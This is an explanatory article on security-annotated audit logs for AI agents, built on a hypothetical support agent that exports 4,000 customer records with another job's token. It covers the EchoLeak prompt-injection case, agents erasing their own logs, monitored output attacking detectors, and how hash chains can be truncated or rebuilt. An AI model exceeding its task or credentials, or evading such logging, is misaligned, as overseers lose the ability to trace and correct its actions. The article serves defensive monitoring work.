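# Security-annotated audit logs for AI agents

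## What a security annotation adds to an ordinary log

A security-annotated audit log records an AI agent's actions along with judgements about what they mean for security. An ordinary log entry might show that an agent ran a database query at 14:02 and that the query succeeded. An annotation could add that the query returned personal data, or that the agent had no reason to run it for its task. Security teams use annotations to find the few actions that matter for security among the thousands an agent can take in an afternoon.

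An agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as querying databases, delegating tasks to other agents and causing effects in outside systems. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it the task and the history so far. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a command, query a database, call a service or send a message. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This loop may repeat five times or run for several hours. Each tool call and each result is an event, and a session is the ordered sequence of all events from one agent working on one task.

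Most of what a log can record about an agent passes through the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines the harness as all code that executes between model calls, and identifies it as the place where audit evidence is created or lost. A database receives a query and a token, while the harness also handles the task and the result, so it is the natural place to record all four together.

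### One export, four kinds of record

Suppose a customer asks a shop to refund one order, and a support agent gets the ticket. Partway through the session, the agent exports 4,000 records from the customer database, using an access token that an administrator had issued to a nightly reporting job. Perhaps the order-lookup tool had failed and the agent came across the token in a configuration file. This example is invented, but its elements are common. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), a paper on a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, describes support agents whose tickets contain names, card numbers and health information, and engineering agents that come across credentials throughout the systems they work on.

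The export service writes a line to its application log, which programmers keep to find out why software misbehaves:

```text
2026-10-05T14:02:11Z INFO export-service GET /customers/export 200 rows=4000 1.8s
```

The code 200 means success, and INFO is the level for routine events. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting such data. Its *Observability primer* defines a log as a timestamped message from a service or other component, and adds that logs usually lack context such as where a call came from. Nothing in this log line connects the export to an agent or to a refund.

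A trace would make that connection. OpenTelemetry describes a trace as the path of one request through several services, divided into spans that each record the timing and some attributes of one unit of work. For the refund ticket, the trace might show two seconds in which the model chose a tool, 1.8 seconds for the export, and then another model call, all nested under the same request. An engineer needs this information to find out why the agent was slow, and it also helps a responder (the person who investigates and contains a security incident). However, the agent's own process usually emits the trace, which makes it weaker as evidence. Ben Naim (2026) points out in *What to Log for AI Agent Activity* that a compromised agent can stop or falsify that output. His employer, ARMO, sells security monitoring and benefits from this argument, but the argument applies to any record that a process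 writes about itself.

An audit log exists for attribution. The glossary entry NIST's *audit log*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a chronological record of system activities. A second entry, NIST's *audit trail*, sets a higher bar: the record must suffice to reconstruct the events around a security-relevant transaction from beginning to result. Each entry in an audit log is a base record, which holds the facts of one event before anybody has judged them:

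```json
{
  "event_id": "ev-7731",
  "time": "2026-10-05T14:02:11Z",
  "actor": "support-agent-7",
  "session": "s-2291",
  "task": "ticket-48213",
  "action": "customer_db.export",
  "resource": "customer_db/customers",
  "credential": "tok-58c",
  "result": "success",
  "records_returned": 4000
}
```

The log entry for the export now includes an actor and a task. Someone who knows the shop well might question the number 4,000, but anyone else would see nothing wrong, because a known agent used a valid token and the call succeeded.

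An audit log is weak evidence unless it is also protected from tampering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while the agent is running and afterwards. Many existing logs fall short. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file in the text format JSON, which a malicious tool can overwrite.

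Even a well-protected audit log stops short of a verdict. Nian and colleagues separate three words that people often run together. Accountability is the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, auditability is the property of a system that makes this possible, and auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence. On those terms the base record above helps to make the export auditable, and somebody still has to decide whether the export was proper. The annotated audit log holds the results of such decisions. It leaves the base record as it stands and attaches annotations through the event ID:

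```json
{
  "event_id": "ev-7731",
  "annotations": [
    {
      "label": "personal data present",
      "severity": "medium",
      "confidence": 0.97,
      "detector": "pii-scan 3.2",
      "judged_at": "2026-10-05T14:02:12Z",
      "evidence": "results/ev-7731: columns name, email, address"
    },
    {
      "label": "outside the task",
      "severity": "high",
      "confidence": 0.85,
      "detector": "task-scope-model 1.4",
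      "judged_at": "2026-10-05T14:02:19Z",
      "evidence": "ticket-48213 text; arguments of ev-7731"
    },
    {
      "label": "credential of another job",
      "severity": "high",
      "confidence": 0.99,
      "detector": "token-owner-rule 2.0",
      "judged_at": "2026-10-05T14:02:12Z",
      "evidence": "token register: tok-58c, issued to nightly-report"
    }
  ]
}
```

With the annotation, a responder who searches for exports outside the task finds this one immediately. With only the audit record, the responder would first need a reason to single out this event, and would then have to open the ticket, check the returned columns and trace the token.

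Ordinary logs already contain some judgement, since a programmer who labels an event INFO has decided that it is routine. The *Application Logging Vocabulary Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, proposes standard event names, including `sensitive_read` for any access to data that an organisation has marked as sensitive. If the shop had marked its customer table, the export would have produced that event. But the programmer chooses the name in advance for every read of the table, so a read that answers a legitimate question gets the same name as the 4,000-record export. The export would not have triggered `authz_fail`, which covers access attempts without entitlement, or `authn_token_reuse`, which covers revoked tokens, because the support agent's token was valid and the database accepted it.

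### The parts of an annotation

Responders search by label, so the label has to come from a fixed list. Severity is how bad the event would be if the label is right, and confidence is how likely the label is to be right. The two vary independently. A possible leak of a master key deserves high severity even at 30 per cent confidence, while an email address in a support ticket may be certain and hardly matter. The "personal data present" label above gets only medium severity because support agents handle personal data all day.

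Security products already exchange records similar to these annotations. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a shared format for security data, has a record class for the output of detection tools. Cisco's *XDR Detection Findings* documents one product's use of that class, with fields for severity, confidence and supporting evidence. Cisco exports each finding separately from the activity records, and the receiving system links the two through event IDs or shared details such as an IP address.

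Confidence is the field most easily misread. In *Detection Finding*, the data-search company Query's version of the same schema, the current confidence field refers to the accuracy of the rule that produced the finding. An older field, now deprecated, held confidence in the reported severity as a percentage. The 0.85 in the refund example is instead the probability that this export was outside this task. Whoever builds the log has to write down which meaning applies, and should check the number against cases with known answers, since claims that a model rates at 0.85 may not be true 85% of the time.

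The detector is the rule, statistical model or AI model that produced the label. The annotation records its version as well as its name, so if version 1.4 of the task model turns out to misread every ticket with an attachment, the security team can find all the labels that version produced and run a corrected version over the same events. The time of judgement shows reviewers which labels were available during an incident. For example, a responder who searched on the first night could not have seen a label that a detector added two weeks later.

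The last part, the pointer to the evidence, lets a person check the label without trusting the detector, and it may take several forms. SafeAI is a toolkit that screens what goes into and out of agents. Its documentation, *Audit Logging*, describes audit entries that contain tags for the kinds of data found, the policy that matched and a written reason. The entries store a hash, a short code computed from the content, instead of the content itself. Someone who later obtains a suspect document can compute its hash and confirm a match, but nobody can recover the document from the hash.

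All these parts are inferences, so they belong outside the base record. Later findings can't change the fact that the export returned 4,000 records, but they can change the judgment that it lay outside the task. For example, the ticket might have an attachment in which a supervisor asked the agent to check whether other customers had the same double charge. The export would then be related to the task, though it might still be far too broad. A responder who finds the attachment adds a new annotation with a name, a time and a pointer to the file. The old annotation stays, because a reviewer will want to know why somebody cut off the agent's access at 14:10.

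This way of revising fits the general rules for audit logs. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* allows a log kept for compliance to be changed only by attaching information to it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA likewise treats the outputs of AI tools as derived data, separate from the authoritative record, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026).

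The third annotation shows how hard it can be to separate fact from judgement. It is a fact, recorded in the token register, that an administrator issued `tok-58c` to the nightly job. It is a judgement that the support agent should not have used it. Authority for an action often passes through a delegation chain, a sequence of people, agents and services. If the nightly job's owner had deliberately lent the job's authority to the support agent, the register entry would still be true, but the agent's use of the token would no longer be suspicious.

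### Alerts, redaction and added context

An alert calls for immediate attention, while an annotation can stay in the log for months until a search finds it. The two are easy to confuse because one detector may produce both, but most annotations should never interrupt anyone. The search and security company Elastic gives an example in *13 million tool calls*, its account of logging the coding agents on its own developers' machines. Those agents constantly read `.env` files, which hold connection settings and often passwords, so an alert for each read would be useless. Elastic writes that a host might normally show about four such reads a day, and that twenty in an hour, on paths outside the project, would deserve a look. Labeling every read makes this comparison possible, and a separate rule determines when to send an alert.

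Alerting has shaped much ordinary security logging. OWASP states that the goal of logging is to be able to alert on specific security events. According to its separate *Logging Cheat Sheet*, organisations collect audit trails and security event logs for different purposes, which often means keeping the two apart.

If the harness redacts an export by replacing every email address with asterisks before it writes the log, the log becomes safer to store but less informative. An annotation adds information without removing any, and the two work well together if the detector runs before the redaction. Without a label, a responder can't tell whether the asterisks replaced a phone number or a production password. Ben Naim recommends stripping prompts, outputs and secrets at the source while keeping their sizes, hashes and labels for the kind of data they contained. SafeAI's format also separates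 redaction from labeling, with `redact` as a possible action on content and the data tags in another field.

Added context, which security tools call enrichment, also differs from a judgement. Query's *Security Finding* describes enrichment as information from an external source and gives the location of an IP address as an example. In the refund case, context would include which team owns the customer table and who approved the agent. This information can be wrong, for example if a register still lists an employee who left in March, and the fix is to correct the register. Fixing a wrong judgement takes a better detector or a second opinion. If a log puts context and judgement in the same field, it is hard to tell which fix applies.

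### Why agents raise the need for annotations

Security teams managed for decades with logs that carried few judgements, so it is fair to ask what agents change.

Ordinary logs are hard to review partly because of their volume. Over about two months, Elastic recorded more than 13 million tool-call events from over 1,100 machines, or roughly 200 per machine per day. A person reading one event per second without sleep would need 150 days to read them all. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, so much of the log shows agents looking around before they act. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, a system for reviewing agent sessions, note that tools make fine-grained events visible but reviewers still have to work out which actions matter for a given conclusion. They were concerned more with the correctness of the agents' work than with its security, but security reviewers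 have to do the same work.

Agent logs are hard to review because of their volume, as web server logs are, and also because the individual actions are often permitted. The support agent is allowed to read customer records, exports are a normal function of the database, and the nightly token is valid. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine warns that permitted steps can combine into an unintended outcome, and argues that an agent's authority should match its current task rather than everything it received at deployment. Conventional access control checks whether a credential may perform an action. In the refund case, a detector needs the text of ticket 48213 to judge whether the action was relevant to answering it.

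The account an action runs under may not identify who took it. Elastic found that monitoring software on a developer's laptop cannot distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's own, because both run under the same account in processes that the developer started. Infosecurity Magazine notes that shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens cause the same problem on servers. In the refund example, the harness recorded `support-agent-7` as the actor, but the database's own log might well show only `nightly-report`. A responder who started with the database log would then spend the first hour investigating the wrong program.

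### Could a responder work it out later?

A sceptic may object that logs don't need to be annotated in advance, because if the raw logs are kept, a responder can run whatever detectors seem useful when something goes wrong. Storage is cheap, most sessions never become incidents, and next year's detectors will be better than today's.

The sceptic is right about labels that depend only on fields in the base record, because these can always be added later. For example, Elastic's team can use one query to find which machines ran an agent that read a private key file last week. The team doesn't need to have labelled anything beforehand, because the log holds the path of every file that the agents read.

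Other labels depend on information that many logs leave out. To compute the label "personal data present" later, a detector needs the content of the result, which many organisations discard for good reasons. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* describes an audit stream for security decisions that deliberately omits tool arguments, prompts and model responses. Elastic also leaves out file contents, prompts and responses, and says this choice won its engineers' acceptance of the whole scheme. A later scan cannot find personal data in such a log, even if the log keeps a hash of the content, because a detector cannot search a hash for names and addresses.

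To label an action "outside the task", a reviewer needs to know the task and often what the agent read while doing it. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney of Datadog, another monitoring company, found in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that application logs may capture an agent's final call without the prompt or retrieved content behind it. Elastic acknowledges that its own log has the same limit. It says that without the prompt, the log doesn't show intent, and a reviewer could detect an agent taken over by hidden instructions only through its actions.

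An annotation such as "credential of another job" depends on the permissions in force at the time of the call, because tokens expire and administrators change roles. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends logging the state of the delegation chain at the time of the call, along with the task, the scope and validity of the authorisation, the inputs and outputs, and the policy system's decision. A responder who looks up `tok-58c` three weeks later may find that it no longer exists or now belongs to somebody else. Data classifications also change. Ben Naim wants sensitivity labels resolved at the time of access because catalogues lag behind, and an agent may read a column the day after somebody reclassified it.

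Working out later what went wrong in a run is difficult even with a complete log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that on Who&When, a benchmark made from logs of failed multi-agent runs, the best of three initial methods identified the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2 per cent of cases. Those runs failed at their tasks rather than at security, and newer models may well do better. If they do, there will be more reason to rerun detectors on old logs, but this will only be possible where the relevant material was kept.

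An organisation can keep the content and judge it whenever it likes, but the log then holds everything sensitive that its agents have touched. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) leans towards this approach, proposing that developers keep complete activity logs for a default initial period, extend the period if an investigation needs it, and redact what goes into incident reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) also recommends collecting as much of an agent's context as possible, but notes that nobody has yet studied in depth how to weigh this against storage costs and data-protection rules. Alternatively, the organisation can judge events as they happen and keep mainly the judgements, but it must then rely on the detectors it had at the time. A mixed policy seems the most sensible: label events as they happen, keep the content for a few weeks in case a label needs checking, and keep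 the labels and base records for much longer. Operators already keep different types of log for different lengths of time. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days and compliance logs for one to seven years, and redacting personal data before anything is logged.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Whether annotations help depends on how often they are right, and three measures express this. Take 1,000 events, of which 20 really returned personal data, and a detector that labels 30 of them:

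| | Labelled | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data returned | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| No personal data returned | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of relevant events that the detector labels, here 15 of 20, or 75 per cent. Precision is the share of labelled events that are relevant, here 15 of 30, or 50 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant events that the detector labels, here 15 of 980, or about 1.5 per cent.

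A false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent sounds harmless, and vendors like to quote such figures. What it means in practice depends on how rare the relevant events are. If *p* is their share of all events, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In the table, *p* is 2 per cent and precision is one half. If the same detector runs on a million events that again contain only 20 relevant ones, it still catches 15 of them but also wrongly labels about 15,300 others, and precision drops to 0.1 per cent. Serious misuse by agents is presumably much closer to the second case, so a false-positive rate without the share of relevant events is of little use to a buyer.

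The precision a label needs depends on its use. Staff would start ignoring an alert with a precision of 0.1 per cent within a day. A label for searching can be much less precise, because a responder rarely searches on one label alone. Low recall does more harm in searches, because a search by label leaves out every event the detector missed, and the results don't show the omission.

Changes that reduce a detector's false positives usually increase its false negatives, and vice versa. Elastic first looked for credential files with a pattern that matched any path containing the word "credentials". It also caught project plans and other documents with the word in their names, so the team narrowed the pattern to files named `credentials`, with or without an extension, and kept separate patterns for `.env` and `.pem` files. This improved precision, but none of these patterns matches a private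 key saved under the common name `id_rsa`, so if an agent read one, the event would be unlabelled.

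## Recording agent actions and attaching annotations

A corrected pattern for `id_rsa` can find last month's reads only if the log recorded file paths. Building an annotated log therefore starts with the base records and the choice of where to capture them.

### Where to record

The export of 4,000 customer records in the refund example passed through several components, each of which can keep a log. The model wrote the tool call, and the harness ran it, perhaps through a tool gateway (a server that checks and forwards tool calls). The host (the machine the agent runs on) started a process, and the network carried the request to the database. The identity provider, which issues and checks credentials, had issued the token `tok-58c` earlier.

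| Recording point | What its log can hold about the export | What its log usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The prompt, any reasoning text, and the tool call as the model wrote it | Whether the call ran, and under which credential |
| Harness | The ticket, the call, the credential and the result, under one session number | Later actions of a script that the agent wrote and scheduled |
| Tool gateway | The arguments, the policy decision, and calls that the gateway refused | Calls that take another route, and often the ticket |
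| Host | Processes, opened files and the user account | The task, and whether a person or an agent gave the command |
| Network | The destination, the time and the amount of data | The content, if the connection is encrypted |
| Identity provider | Who received `tok-58c`, with which permissions, until when | What the holder did with it afterwards |

Most builders should start with the harness. Elastic, for example, logs its developers' coding agents through the coding tool Cursor, which can start an outside program at set points in a session and pass it a description of the current event. Elastic registered a script of about 280 lines for thirteen of these points, including the start of a session, the moments before and after a shell command, and the launch of a sub-agent. At some points Cursor waits for the program to return allow, deny or ask. Elastic's script always returns allow, and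 does so before it writes anything to disk, so that a file-system error can't freeze a developer's agent. As a result, a command can run without leaving a record. An organisation that needs a complete log might prefer to block the action instead, and Cursor has a setting that does this if the program fails.

Recorders can also fail unnoticed. Cursor reads its hook settings only when it starts, so Elastic's deployment tools reported success everywhere while no events arrived from machines where Cursor was already running. On Linux, where Elastic distributed the script through its company Cursor account, a developer who logs in with a personal account produces no records. An empty log looks the same whether the agent did nothing or the recorder never ran. Elastic addresses this by comparing the log with a separate inventory of machines that have the agent installed, and by treating an active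 machine that stops sending events as a warning.

Official US guidance recommends recording at several points, with monitoring at the model, harness, host and network layers, according to a summary in the National Law Review. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published the guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, in October 2026. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

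A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that this list omits identity. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, he argues that a deployed agent acts through service accounts, API tokens and permissions that one service grants another, and that the logs about these are independent evidence because agents don't write them. Mitiga has a commercial interest in such logs, but the refund example supports him. Even with perfect model, harness, host and network logs of the export, a responder would still need the identity provider's register to learn that `tok-58c` belonged to the nightly job. The agencies do mention managing credentials as part of preparation and revoking them as part of the response, but they omit identity from what to monitor.

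Identity logs alone are also insufficient, since they would show a valid token in use. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that network, endpoint and identity monitoring may all miss unauthorised agent actions and prompt injection (hidden instructions in text the agent reads). ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they also wanted records of the agent's reasoning. A sensible minimum is therefore the harness log plus one log that neither the agent nor its harness can write to, such as the database's own log.

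Two logs are only useful together if a responder can match their entries. This is easiest when the harness sends its session number with every call and the database stores it. If the database can't store the number, the responder has to match entries by credential and time. That works for a single export at 14:02:11, but it fails when ten agents share a token and each makes several calls a second.

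### Fields that later judgements need

A detector can use only the facts in the record or in material that the record points to. To support all three labels, the base record for the export needs some further fields:

```json
{
  "event_id": "ev-7731",
  "phase": "after execution",
  "decision_event": "ev-7730",
  "model": "example-model 2026-08-14",
  "harness_version": "5.2.1",
  "task_ref": "tasks/ticket-48213/as-given",
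  "delegation": ["support-lead", "ticket-router", "support-agent-7"],
  "credential": "tok-58c",
  "arguments": {"table": "customers", "filter": null},
  "result_ref": "results/ev-7731",
  "policy_decision": {"result": "allowed", "policy_version": "31"}
}
```

The arguments show that the agent received all 4,000 customer records because it requested the customer table with no filter. A detector that compares this request with a ticket about one order has a strong reason to label it "outside the task". The harness should save the ticket as the agent received it, because support staff edit and close tickets. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend instructions that identify the task's scope and any restrictions. These also help the detector, which can check an action more reliably against a written restriction than against a guess about what the customer wanted.

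The delegation field lists who passed the task on, so a detector can compare this chain with the owner of the token. The policy decision shows which version of the access rules allowed the call. If those rules were wrong, the security team can find every other action that version allowed.

Recording model and harness versions can help explain why an agent's behaviour changed from one week to the next. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends recording the exact model and system version, along with settings such as the temperature (how random the model's choices are) and the random seed, because an investigator may need to rerun the agent under the same conditions. The paper also recommends that developers keep change logs for the model and the surrounding code.

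Its list for tools includes more information than most logs provide. An investigator should be able to learn the tool's version and errors, its state before and after the agent used it, and whether the agent gained access with a user's credentials, the developer's credentials, or an account the agent created. Some of this information never passes through the agent. If an agent operates a web browser, its log may consist of screenshots, which won't show that somebody accepted a site's data-collection terms in an earlier session.

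The paper's case study, EchoLeak, shows why these fields matter. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that researchers found and Microsoft fixed in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The public advisories explained what happened, but not whether the model had mistaken the email for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the output and the reasoning text. The reasoning text would still be imperfect evidence, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the model's answer.

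Refused calls belong in the log too. Suppose the support agent had tried two other tokens and failed before it found `tok-58c`. A log of only successful calls would show one export with a valid token and omit that the agent had tried tokens until one worked. The National Law Review's summary lists rejected actions and tool calls among the evidence that organisations should preserve under the October practices.

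Elastic learned that the arrangement of fields also matters. Its first version saved who acted and Cursor's full description of the event, on the assumption that the search system could handle the rest. But the details were nested three levels deep, under names that varied by event type, so each search had to allow for every variant. Elastic then copied the searchable facts, such as the command, file path and tool name, into fields with fixed names, and kept the original description beside them. The original proved useful when Cursor added new information, because the log captured it before anyone had written code for it.

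### What existing formats offer

No common format for agent logs has won general acceptance, and the available ones differ most in how they treat judgements.

GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* explains how the code-hosting service marks agent activity in its business customers' audit logs. It lists four key fields: the action, a flag that the actor is an agent, a session identifier, and the person who initiated the event. The session identifier appears only if the event came from an agent session. These fields show who is behind a change, which Elastic's host monitoring could not do, but none of them records a judgement.

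*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more ambitious log format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the body that sets internet standards. It expires in February 2027 and has no official standing, although its title calls it a standard. Its most useful idea is a required field that shows whether the recorder wrote the record before, during or after the action. A refusal logged only afterwards does not prove that anything stopped the action. For systems classed as high-risk under EU law, the draft requires a record of the permission before any action that changes outside data, and it expects a second record of the outcome. By this standard, Elastic's log is weaker than it looks. Its script runs before a shell command does, but it gives permission before it writes the record, so the command may already be running when the record reaches the disk.

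The closest thing to an annotation in Sharif's draft is an optional `risk_score` between 0 and 1, defined as the agent's own assessment of the action's risk. An agent that believed the export was a reasonable way to settle a refund would presumably score it low. The format has no fields for a detector's name, version or evidence. The draft also lists reasons for refusal, such as a missing permission or a revoked identity. These are security judgements, but they apply only to refused actions, so they don't cover the export, which the database accepted.

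OpenTelemetry has conventions for generative AI. As of late 2025, its maintainers still marked them as in development, so field names could change. The conventions covered model calls, agent runs and tool executions, but omitted tool arguments and results unless the operator opted in. They also included an event for evaluation results, with a score, a label and an explanation. The event was meant for evaluating the quality of AI output, but a team could use the same fields for security labels.

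| Format | Tool arguments and results | Nearest place for a security judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Name of the action | None among the four key fields |
| Elastic | Commands and file paths, no file contents | None in its sample entry |
| Sharif | Hashes only | The agent's own risk score; reasons for refusal |
| OpenTelemetry (late 2025) | Optional | Evaluation event |
| Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework | Depends on the type of activity | A record class for detection findings |

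Only the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework has a record type made for this purpose, which Cisco's findings use. A practical design would record events in whatever format the harness supports and write the annotations as findings in this schema that refer to events by ID. A SIEM, the system an organisation uses to collect and search its security logs, can then load both the events and the findings.

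Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores only hashes, even for the description of a delegated task. This protects privacy, but a detector that has only the log can't judge whether an action fitted its task. An annotated log therefore needs the separate, access-controlled store that the draft allows for the raw material, linked through the record's identifier.

### When to run the detectors

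A detector can judge an action before it runs, within seconds afterwards, or much later during an investigation.

Only a judgement made before an action runs can prevent harm. In the refund example, a rule that looks up the token's owner could have stopped the export in a few milliseconds. But every judgement at this stage makes the agent wait. If an AI model needs two seconds to judge each call, a session of 1,000 calls takes 33 minutes longer. The detector also has less information, because the result doesn't exist yet. It can detect that the agent asked for the whole customer table, but it can't count the rows or find a card number in a free-text field. Someone also has to decide in advance whether actions go ahead unjudged or the agents stop working if the detector crashes.

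Within seconds of the action, the detector also has the action's result, and the token register and data catalogue still reflect conditions at the time of the call. The agent doesn't wait for the detector to finish. In the example, the personal data scan finished one second after the export, and the task model finished eight seconds after the export. By then the records had left the database, but a responder or an automatic rule could still stop the agent from sending them anywhere.

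The cost of this approach grows with the number of events. Elastic's 13 million events in two months come to about 213,000 a day. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per judgement, judging all of them with an AI model would cost $213 a day. A judgement about the task costs more than one about a file name, because the model has to read the ticket and the preceding events each time. Many teams will want to run cheap rules on everything and send only the events those rules select to a model. If the rules select 5 per cent, the model has about 10,700 events a day to judge. This filtering reduces recall, because a model cannot recover relevant events that the rules miss, however much it improves. If the rules catch 90 per cent of the relevant events and the model recognises 80 per cent of those, the two together catch 72 per cent.

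Cost hardly matters during an investigation, because the responder needs judgements on perhaps fifty sessions instead of millions of events. A team can use its best model and have a person spend several hours on the review. The detector can also use records of what happened next. An export that the agent then reduced to one customer's order looks careless, while an export followed by an upload to an unknown address looks like theft, and no detector could have distinguished them at 14:02. According to the National Law Review, the October practices recommend that at this stage people verify the key facts and models from outside the original model's family cross-check them. A model from the same family may make the same mistakes. A detector run this late can't prevent anything, and it depends on what the organisation has kept.

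For the refund case I would expect a sensible division of labour to look like this... 

the token rule runs before the call, the scan for personal data and the task model run just after it, and judgements about whole sequences of actions wait until somebody has a reason to investigate.

### Replacing a judgement without erasing it

Suppose version 1.4 of the task model did miss ticket attachments, and in November the security team runs version 1.5 over October's events. The new version takes the supervisor's request into account and writes a new annotation:

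```json
{
  "annotation_id": "an-90417",
  "event_id": "ev-7731",
  "label": "broader than the task",
  "severity": "medium",
  "confidence": 0.88,
  "detector": "task-scope-model 1.5",
  "judged_at": "2026-11-03T09:20:44Z",
  "evidence": "ticket-48213 text and attachment; arguments of ev-7731",
  "replaces": "an-77102"
}
```

The old annotation, `an-77102`, stays in the log unchanged. A responder who wants the best current view can use the `replaces` field to search for annotations that no other annotation replaces. A reviewer who wants to know whether a colleague was right to cut off the agent's access at 14:10 on 5 October can search for annotations with a `judged_at` before that time, and gets the label "outside the task" with a confidence of 0.85.

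If the detector is an AI model, its version number has to change whenever the model or its instructions change, since rewording an instruction can change thousands of labels. Before switching versions, the team can run both on the same 1,000 events and have a person check only the events they label differently. This is much faster than checking every event, but it won't find mistakes that both versions make.

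A detector should also leave a record when it finds nothing. Otherwise a responder can't tell whether an unlabelled event passed the check or never went through it. One record per batch is enough if it gives the detector's version, the first and last event, how many events it examined and how many it failed to process. If the personal data scan was down from 13:00 to 15:00, only these records would show that unlabelled events from those two hours may still contain personal data.

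Labels about causes will change more often than labels about actions. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. They treat an action that follows a prompt injection as instructed by the attacker. The unfiltered export of the table might therefore be a control incident if the agent initiated it without instruction, but not if the agent was following hidden text in the ticket. A responder on the first night rarely knows which happened, so it is safer to label the action first and add the cause as a separate annotation once somebody has established it.

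### Protecting the records

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of what it did, so the first protection is to store the log where the agent can't write. Elastic's local log files don't meet this condition. Only the developer's account can open them, but the coding agent runs under that account. The events are protected only after a separate program has sent them to the central system. In a stricter design, the harness or gateway immediately sends each record to an "append-only" service, which accepts new records but refuses changes and deletions.

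Sharif's draft lets agents with weak identity checks write their own records, provided the log marks those records as self-written. For agents at the middle of its five trust levels or above, it recommends an independent recorder with its own signing key. The draft argues that such a recorder has no incentive to omit anything. That may be true of the software, but the company operating it could well have a reason to hide an embarrassing incident.

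Detectors read whatever the agent wrote, and that text may contain instructions aimed at them. Under the October practices, organisations should treat monitored output as a possible attack on the monitor, according to the National Law Review. Detectors should therefore have permission only to add annotations.

A hash chain makes later changes to the log visible because each record stores a hash of the one before it. Real chains use SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a 256-bit number. They first put each record into a fixed layout so that the same facts always give the same hash. A toy hash function could multiply the previous hash by 31, add the number of records returned, and take the remainder after division by 997.

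| Record | Records returned | Previous hash, stored in the record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read ticket | 3 | none (counts as 0) | 31 × 0 + 3 → 3 |
| 2. Export customers | 4,000 | 3 | 31 × 3 + 4,000 = 4,093 → 105 |
| 3. Issue refund | 1 | 105 | 31 × 105 + 1 = 3,256 → 265 |

Suppose someone changes the 4,000 in record 2 to 40. The hash of record 2 is now 133, but record 3 still stores 105, and anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch. Deleting record 2 also fails, because record 3 stores 105 while the record now before it has the hash 3. (The toy function is easy to fool: 3,003 would give the same hash as 4,000. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.)

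Two kinds of tampering pass the check. The first is deleting records from the end. If someone deletes record 3, the remaining two still match, and that person can then change record 2 undetected because no later record stores its hash. The second is rebuilding the chain. Someone changes the 4,000 to 40, writes 133 into record 3 as the previous hash, and gets a new final hash of 136, so every comparison succeeds. Anyone who can overwrite the whole file can do this, because the calculation is public and takes a computer milliseconds. Digital signatures prevent a rebuild by someone without the signing key, but they don't prevent deleting records from the end, and they don't help if the attacker controls the recorder that holds the key.

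Both methods fail if an outside witness has a copy of the latest hash. The witness is a separate system, preferably run by another team or company, that regularly receives a short message such as "3 records, latest hash 265". A shortened log has only two records, and a rebuilt one ends in 136, so neither matches the message. The witness doesn't need to see the records' contents, so it adds little privacy risk. It protects only the records covered by the last message. If an agent makes 1,000 calls an hour and the recorder reports every minute, about 17 records can be exposed at any time.

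Sharif's draft ends each session with a closing record that contains a single hash computed over the whole chain, and it recommends storing this hash in a separate append-only system. The hash doesn't exist until the session closes, which may take many hours. If the agent crashes, there is no closing record, and the draft has monitoring systems add a substitute. Someone who cuts off the end of a log can therefore make it look like a crash. The draft's optional independent timestamps on individual records would help prevent this, as would regular reports to a witness.

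Deletion requests under privacy law cause another difficulty, because removing a record breaks the chain. The draft replaces the record with a marker that keeps the original hash, and checkers then accept the gap. However, an intruder with write access could hide evidence by replacing the record of the export with a marker that cites a privacy request. Keeping names and addresses out of the chain from the start avoids most of these problems. The chained record then holds only a pointer to the result, so an administrator can delete the result without changing the chain.

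Annotations need the same protection as the base records, but in a separate hash chain. If they were part of the base record, each new annotation would change that record's hash and look like tampering. CISA's logging guidance also makes this separation by treating AI outputs as derived data.

A hash chain can't show that a record was accurate when the recorder wrote it. If the harness logged 40 rows when the database returned 4,000, the chain preserves the wrong number, and only a comparison with the database's own log would reveal the error.

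### How long to keep the log

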